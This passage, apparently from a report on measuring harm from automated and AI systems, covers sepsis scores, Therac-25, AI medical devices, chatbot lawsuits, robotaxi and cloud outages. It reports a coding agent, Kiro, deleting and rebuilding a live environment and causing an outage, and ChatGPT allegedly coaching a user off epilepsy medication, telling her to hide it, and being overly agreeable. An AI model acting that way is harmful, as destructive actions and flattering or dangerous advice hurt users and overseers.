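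Studies without randomisation often produce the most striking numbers. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an AI warning system. Those percentages imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the researchers put it at 18% after adjusting for differences between the patients. About a quarter of the apparent benefit therefore came from treating a different mix of people, and unmeasured changes could account for more. The University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* describes another large effect. However, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found that several estimates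 from controlled studies in this field showed no effect or were too imprecise to interpret.

Good results for one system are weak evidence that another will work. Hospitals tend to run trials of systems that they have designed carefully and expect to work. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without a trial, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version affects deaths.

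### Deaths without an incident

The AI Incident Database has an entry on the sepsis model, which includes the article *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The entry concerns the model's error rates rather than any patient's death. Databases that mainly record sudden events will miss most harm of this kind, and better reporting by hospitals would not solve the problem.

Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, where about 10% of sepsis patients died in hospital. When one of these patients dies after the model has failed to raise an alert, the records show a death from sepsis, which is common, but not whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment or whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. The doctors can't know either, so they have no incident to report.

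The harm could nevertheless be large. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Suppose staff come to rely on a bad score's alerts, start treatment an hour late as a result, and the death rate among sepsis patients rises by 4%, from 10% to 10.4%. A hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year would have 104 deaths instead of 100. It would be unlikely to notice the four extra deaths, because chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by about ten in either direction.

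American hospitals admit about 1.7 million adults with sepsis a year. If the bad score affected a tenth of them, it would cause about 680 extra deaths a year, nearly twice as many as died in the two 737 MAX crashes. No study has shown that any score has caused deaths on this scale, but existing studies would probably not have detected them.

Researchers could use a comparison group to detect the extra deaths without identifying individual victims, just as a comparison with normal death rates revealed the toll of the 2003 blackout in New York. But they would need about 90,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to 10.4% at the usual level of statistical significance. The four health systems had 7,401 in total. Randomising whole hospitals would require even more patients, because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

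Large hospital chains could gather such numbers by introducing or upgrading a score at their hospitals in random order and using the hospitals still waiting as the comparison. One American chain introduced a warning system at 19 hospitals in stages, though not in random order.

Treatment delays are much easier to measure than extra deaths. In a randomised trial that Taj and colleagues reviewed, 598 emergency patients were enough to show that a sepsis alert, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the average wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. A trial of similar size could show that a score lengthened the wait by an hour, years before anyone could measure any extra deaths.

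## Medical devices and chatbots that harm people directly

A hospital score can hurt a patient only through what staff do or fail to do. A radiation machine acts directly on the patient's body, and a chatbot often advises someone with no doctor present. When these products go wrong, the victim can usually be identified and sometimes has a lawyer, but it can still be hard to establish that the product caused the injury.

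### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only 11 of the machines. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieced together the standard account from public documents.

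For shallow tumours, the machine used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong place, the full-strength beam could reach the patient without passing through the target. The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, independent circuits that blocked the beam when the turntable was out of position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

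The best-known fault was a matter of timing:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the software began setting the magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor back and changed the "x" to "e" for electrons.
3. The part of the software that controlled the turntable used the correction. The part that set the beam had stopped checking for changes and kept the X-ray strength.
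4. The screen showed an electron treatment, so the operator switched on the beam.

This was a race condition, the same kind of fault that stalled the alarms in Ohio in 2003. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a patient who should have received 180 rads got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its interlocks cut off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses.

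A second fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position whenever a certain number was not zero. It added one to that number on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. The number could take only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

AECL found it hard to believe that its machine was responsible. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors. After the first overdose, in Georgia, it told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. They guessed that a switch had failed, changed the design around it and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When staff at Yakima reported an earlier burn, AECL replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have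 caused it. The fault came to light only after a second accident in Tyler. AECL's engineer had typed too slowly to trigger the error, but the hospital's physicist and the operator practised the correction until they could type it fast enough.

AECL first responded by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key. In February 1987, after pressure from the FDA and hospitals, it announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse at a dangerous level, as Leveson and Turner describe. A better program would have prevented these overdoses, but the independent circuit also protected patients from software errors nobody had found. The label for this case is fixed-rule automation.

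### What the FDA learns about AI devices

Hospitals had no duty to report the first Therac-25 accidents. A 1990 law requires them to tell the FDA about deaths that a device may have caused, and to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. Manufacturers must pass on what they learn to the FDA, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

The reports give early warning but can't establish a cause. They often lack detail, several may describe the same event, and the FDA redacts trade secrets before publishing them. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 were about Medtronic heart monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms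 or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong.

The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, up from 1,451 authorised by the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* notes that none of them uses generative AI. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

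In a letter to *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls, or about three each. Some 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters. A recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, and it doesn't show that the AI was the faulty part. Early recalls still suggest problems that testing could have caught. The FDA does not require makers of most AI devices to test them on patients. A maker can instead show that its product resembles an earlier one, even if the earlier one had no AI.

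The FDA also has fewer people to look for such problems. The unit that assessed AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, and former staff told Reuters that some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled.

### Surgical navigation with AI added

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, its maker at the time, Johnson & Johnson's Acclarent unit, added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

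Reuters found that from late 2021 to November 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events involving the system, with at least 10 people injured. In the roughly three years before that, it had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Most of the injuries in the later period allegedly happened after the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

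Reports therefore rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons had performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the harm rate would be unchanged. Nobody has published the number of operations, so the rise in reports can at best suggest that the harm rate increased.

Both stroke patients are suing. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to tell whether the software or the surgeon contributed more to the injuries. He was a paid consultant to Acclarent. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

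That reply is right about the reports, but AECL also had no evidence against its machine until a hospital reproduced the fault. A test could compare the position on TruDi's screen with the instrument's true position, with and without the AI features. This would be far more informative than additional reports. The provisional label is "probably learned model", if the software contributed at all.

### The chatbot lawsuits

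Most of the deaths that families blame on chatbots are suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Another suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge refused to pause that case in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

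Other suits concern medical advice. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had taken the epilepsy drug lamotrigine for years and feared it was affecting her speech in job interviews. When she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose in January 2026, it at first recommended medical supervision. Her parents allege that it then gave her a plan to stop the drug in about 25 days, advised her to hide the change from her doctor, and encouraged her to continue the plan after she reported a seizure. She died around 12 February (IBTimes UK, *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, 2026). OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

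California courts have grouped many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, which began with an order of 3 February 2026 (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which is generally easier to prove than an allegation that ChatGPT caused a particular death. At the start of December, it was still undecided whether OpenAI was liable to the families (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

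In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families over Character.AI's chatbots, which play characters and are popular with teenagers. The settlements meant that no court would rule in these cases on whether the chatbots had caused any deaths. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

The label for the chatbot cases is "learned model", although the link to each death is still an allegation.

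### OpenAI's figures and safeguards

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week out of more than 800 million users (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025). The figure counts people who were already in danger, or seemed to be, and doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

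By then, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It announced stronger protections for teenagers, a way to add trusted contacts, and the use of slower reasoning models for conversations with signs of acute distress (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It began sending such conversations to those models, and later added safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into the next.

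OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unwanted responses by 65 to 80%. On a test that OpenAI wrote for conversations about suicide, the share of responses that met the company's own standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

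### From 2 to 110,025

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, includes a case study on chatbots and self-harm which shows that a raw count can be badly misleading. The case study covers US conversations in which someone seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages either or fails to discourage them.

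| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm count from the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Individual cases behind that count | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

In the first row, the harm total rose at least 5,000-fold in a year. Almost all of the increase comes from two entries, OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. A language model had assigned each entry a range for the number of harms, so a company's estimate of how many users were at risk was counted as if a chatbot had harmed them. The remaining 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and a general warning from psychologists. In the OECD's monitor, the researchers found one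 individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates.

Their own estimate started with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to estimate the number of relevant conversations, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share with a bad response. That share fell from 60% to about 33%, so they classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for uncertainty, 31.6% of the simulated outcomes were unclassifiable and 9.8% were "escalating".

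The estimated fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots too. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 4 million is probably too high an estimate of bad responses in ordinary use. The harm rate may well have fallen, since newer models do seem to handle these conversations better. But teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases, could be faring worse even as the average improves. The number of bad responses is also a poor guide to the number of deaths.

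### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Chat logs preserve what a chatbot wrote, often in distressing detail. They can't show what the person would have done without it.

Coincidence alone would produce many such logs. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, there would be 72,000 suicides among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. Neither change would be visible in national statistics, and the prevented deaths would never appear in a lawsuit or an incident database.

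Wan's case is easier to trace than most because it left physical evidence. The complaint says the lamotrigine level in her body was a fifth of the lowest effective level, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medicine, and Wan might have reduced her dose without ChatGPT.

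There is some evidence that chatbots help people, but it is limited on the most important questions. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, their therapy chatbot. Among 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in those who used it for four weeks than in those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations, unlike most of those in which people confide in ChatGPT. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Those students may be right, but as with the claims in the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

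OpenAI could introduce new safeguards to users in random order, as hospital chains could with risk scores, and track signs of crisis. It would learn much more this way than outsiders can. Deaths would still be hard to count without linking accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems.

### Who can withdraw the product?

The maker of a faulty medical device has a legal duty to report the fault, and a regulator can order a recall, although makers usually recall devices voluntarily. This process can be slow. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, 11 months after the first overdose, and another patient received a fatal dose eight months later. After four years of reports about TruDi, it is still unclear whether its AI is at fault.

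A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace it for everyone almost at once, which nobody can do with a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, three days after releasing it, because the update made the model far too eager to agree with users. It removed GPT-4o that August but restored it to paying customers within days when they complained. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and took it out of ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after the death of Wan, who had been using it. The company could technically have done so months earlier.

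No US regulator clearly has the power to recall general-purpose chatbots, as the FDA does for medical devices. The FDA regulates only some health software as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026), and in 2026 it was still seeking comments on how to handle devices that use generative AI.

In court, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It has argued this in suits over a shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). In November it made the same argument against 41 suits over a school shooting in Canada, calling ChatGPT a changing online service in a filing quoted by Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If judges agree, families could lose the claims that treat ChatGPT as a defective product and would have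 to rely on others, such as negligence.

One family suing OpenAI has asked for something close to a recall of ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after months discussing philosophy with the chatbot. His parents want a San Francisco court to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

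## Shared software and suppliers: many units failing at once

A company can replace a chatbot for every user in one evening, so a faulty replacement can break it for all of them. Robotaxi fleets, office computers and websites on rented servers carry the same risk, because each group runs many copies of one program. Tyres and bearings wear out at different times because they are exposed to different amounts of heat, dirt and use. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first day, and every copy that meets the conditions that expose it will fail in the same way.

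### A thousand copies

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 machines, and each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. In the first fleet, the machines fail independently. In the second, they all depend on a single component, so either all of them fail or none does.

| | Independent machines | Machines that share a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
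| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more failures on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 3 years |
| All 1,000 on one day | Effectively never | About once in 3 years |

Over a long enough period, both fleets have the same harm rate, and the fleet with the shared fault looks better on most days. But a city that can tow one car a day indefinitely could not clear a thousand that failed on the same evening.

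Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have described the mixture with a "beta factor", the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to all units. In the example, the whole fleet fails about once in 270 years if beta is 1%, and about once in 27 years if it is 10%. Independent failures contribute almost nothing to either figure. Even thorough testing of single machines can therefore leave the chance of a mass failure almost unknown.

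For many units to fail at once, a shared fault also needs a trigger that reaches them together. Waymo's school bus fault had no such trigger, because each car encountered school buses separately. A blackout, a lost connection or a bad update can affect thousands of units within minutes, as voltage dips affected dozens of Virginia's data centres.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can go, then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had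 introduced these requests as a precaution in its early deployments, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

The best figures come from Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo had first claimed that these figures were confidential. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the filing describes no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

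According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the afternoon at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. She said problems with the cars began almost immediately.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakes stops for cars when its summary of the hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car by hand.

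Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so 1,593 is a maximum for long stops at dark signals. The figure doesn't cover all the disruption, because it leaves out stops of 90 seconds or less, which also hold up traffic at a busy junction.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. The published accounts don't mention anyone harmed by these delays, but such harm would be hard to identify, as it is with a missed sepsis alert.

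City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Fast Company's reporting from city records, describes the 31 calls as unanswered, but Carroll's testimony was about long holds. According to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, a later Fast Company review of records from three cities found that San Francisco's 911 calls rose by 40% and its dispatchers spent nearly three hours on the phone to Waymo.

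Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked the company to get its cars off the road immediately. Two days later, Lurie told reporters that Waymo had complied but needed to be more proactive, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

The stoppage was a common-mode failure, but it was also partly a cascade. In an article for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may give a blocked car permission to go before they clear the car in front of it, so the blocked car still can't move.

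The incident is classified as fixed-rule automation because the harm came from the rule that a car must wait for its answer. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called it a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

### Eighty questions a minute

A simple rule from queueing theory explains why the cars could manage for hours and then get stuck in large numbers. A team keeps up with its requests only while

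arrival rate × handling time < number of staff

The left side is the average number of people who need to be working at once. If 40 staff are on duty and each answer takes one minute, they can answer 40 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait when 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 80 arrive, the backlog at first grows by 40 a minute, and about 200 cars are waiting after five minutes.

The backlog eventually stops growing, because a waiting car can't ask about another junction. Suppose there are 800 cars and each asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving, which gives the 80 requests a minute. As cars get stuck, requests fall until they match the 40 a minute that staff can answer. By then only 400 cars are moving. Staff are helping 40 of the others and 360 are in the queue, so each car stops for 10 minutes after every 10 minutes of driving.

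Half the fleet is therefore blocking the road, although every car works as designed and staff answer every request within a minute of picking it up. In this example, doubling the staff would nearly eliminate the queue, as would software that needed help half as often.

These numbers are not Waymo's. The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but its representatives declined to tell the hearing the ratio of remote staff to cars, or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. Without knowing how often requests for help arrive and how long each one takes, outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency the team could handle.

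Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often, and it gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would cost more than software and have little to do on most days, but they would help in any emergency, including those the software can't help with because its designers did not anticipate them.

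In November 2026, flooding had a similar effect. Several Waymos stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there on 18 November (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The blackout software did not help with flooding. Five days later, Waymo withdrew its Bay Area cars before the next storm (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). This probably prevented more cars from getting stuck, but it left the region without the service at the start of Thanksgiving week. A company can also take this precaution only for emergencies that have been forecast.

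### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The cars in San Francisco could still reach remote assistance, but it had too few staff. In Wuhan, where more than 100 of Baidu's taxis stopped on one evening, the connection to remote assistance probably failed, and passengers found the emergency channels little help too.

FintecDaily reported that one passenger's car stuttered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. Another passenger told 凤凰网科技 that calls made with the button repeatedly disconnected and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. According to The Standard, the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic and called the police instead.

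No official cause appears to have been published, though the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would make their conclusions public. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. The explanation that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud fits what the agent told the passenger but is unconfirmed.

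Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the cars' "safe stop" mechanism was not designed for many cars using it at once. Stopping is usually a sensible precaution for one car with a fault, and other drivers can go around it. But when a hundred cars stop on ring roads and elevated highways, they create a new hazard that testing one car at a time would not reveal.

The outage led China to suspend new permits for driverless cars, which kept operators from adding vehicles or starting new tests, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, which had no part in the outage. In June, officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard requiring cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems, 凤凰网科技 reported. Baidu's taxis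 returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August, about four months after they had stopped.

### A backup with the same mistake

Redundancy protects against independent failures. If a computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day and its backup has the same chance, both fail on about one day in a million. But if the two run the same program on the same data, whatever stops one will probably stop the other, and the chance of both failing is close to one in a thousand.

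Britain's air traffic service, NATS, had this problem on 28 August 2023. Its computers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. Two points on the route, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy, had the same code, DVL. When the software worked out the British part of the route, it picked the wrong one, which put the exit from British airspace before the entry. It had no rule for handling this error, so it shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and also shut down, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

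Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, and they had about four hours of stored flight plans. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour, while hundreds were arriving. The queueing rule applies here too, so NATS had to restrict the number of flights. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found in 2024 that the failure had disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys and cost airlines, passengers and others between £75 million and £100 million.

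The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans before this one, so an engineer would have had good reason to call it reliable. Repairs were slow because it was a public holiday and the engineer who could fully restart the system needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS staff called the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and it soon identified the fault. The case counts as a failure of fixed-rule automation.

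### CrowdStrike

Many hospitals, airlines and banks buy the same security software. One such program is CrowdStrike's Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, a Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's own root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a miscount:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of attack detection. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.
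2. For five months, every update told the program to accept anything as the twenty-first item, so it never looked for it.
3. The July update was the first to ask for a particular value there. The program read past the end of its list, into memory that did not belong to it.
4. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer. Many machines restarted, loaded the same update and crashed again.

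CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but machines that crashed on starting could rarely stay on long enough to download the correction. In most cases, someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete a file. If each of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken over 2 million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. Thousands of organisations worked in parallel, and some machines recovered after repeated restarts.

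Those machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was out of proportion because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, including $1.94 billion in health care, $1.15 billion in banking and $860 million at airlines. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Other airlines recovered sooner. Delta's chief executive said its crew-assignment system couldn't keep up with the changes, so a backlog prolonged the crisis after the computers were working again.

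The effect on patients is less certain. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego used scans of the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals, and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that services had failed at 759 of them, about a third. Of the 1,098 failed services, 239 directly supported patient care, such as access to records and medical images. CrowdStrike rejected the method because the researchers had not checked the findings with the hospitals. The scans show that services stopped responding that day, but some may have failed for other reasons, and the scans can't show whether any patient got worse.

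The label is ordinary software. Falcon uses machine learning to recognise some attacks, but the crash came from the counting error.

### Amazon's cloud

Many organisations rent computers and storage from a cloud provider instead of owning them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest provider, and its busiest region is in Northern Virginia. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault there began to disrupt websites and apps around the world. It took down Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Ring doorbells, the online services of several British banks and many others. Some AWS services did not recover until the afternoon of 20 October.

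Amazon said in a public summary that the fault began in the system that maintains addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One program wrote plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, applied them. Amazon ran three copies so that the work could continue if one failed. That night one copy was unusually slow and applied an old plan just after another copy had applied a newer one. The faster copy then deleted plans it identified as out of date, including the old plan that was now in use. This left DynamoDB without any address, and the automation could not repair the error.

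This was a race condition, like the faults in the Therac-25 and in Ohio's alarm software, and it could not have happened with a single copy. The coordination Amazon had added between copies to protect against one kind of failure introduced another kind.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then, a system that manages AWS's rented computers had lost contact with many of the physical machines. It tried to renew contact with all of them at once, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and had to be queued again. Amazon called this "congestive collapse". It was worse than the robotaxi queue, where staff kept answering 40 requests a minute, because here the backlog itself made the work fail. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system before it could catch up.

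Both the addressing system and the system that collapsed are fixed-rule automation. Most customers of the British banks had probably never heard of DynamoDB, and the banks may not have known how many of their other suppliers relied on it.

### The dispute over Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, one of Amazon's own AI tools, had caused a smaller AWS disruption in December 2025. Kiro is a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can write code and carry out changes for an engineer. According to the newspaper's sources inside Amazon, engineers let Kiro fix a problem, and its solution was to delete a working environment and build it again. A service in China was unavailable for 13 hours.

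Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. The engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The incident affected only the tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one region. Amazon added that it had since begun requiring a second review before staff can change live systems.

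The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Excess permissions explain why the deletion was possible but not why deletion seemed a good way to fix the problem, and Amazon's public reply offered no other explanation for that choice. If the newspaper's sources are right, the case counts as "probably learned model", with a human failure to limit what the model could do. Engineers deleted live systems by mistake long before coding agents existed. To find out whether agents do it more often, one would need to know how many changes agents and people each made, and how many disruptions followed each group's changes. Amazon has not published these numbers.

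The harm was minor and came from one bad choice by one agent. But many engineers use the same model, which could lead to a common-mode failure. A hundred copies of it could easily make the same mistake when fixing a fault, which would be unlikely among a hundred engineers.

### Staged rollout and its price

The easiest way to protect against a bad update is to send it to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its July update to a random 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been serious, but technicians could have repaired them much sooner, and few customers would have lost all their computers.

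CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It did not stage the frequent updates that describe new attacks, because they are meant to reach every customer before the attackers do. It has since begun to stage those too and lets customers decide when to install them, so some computers wait longer for protection. If a new attack is spreading quickly, even a few hours' delay could do more harm than the occasional bad update.

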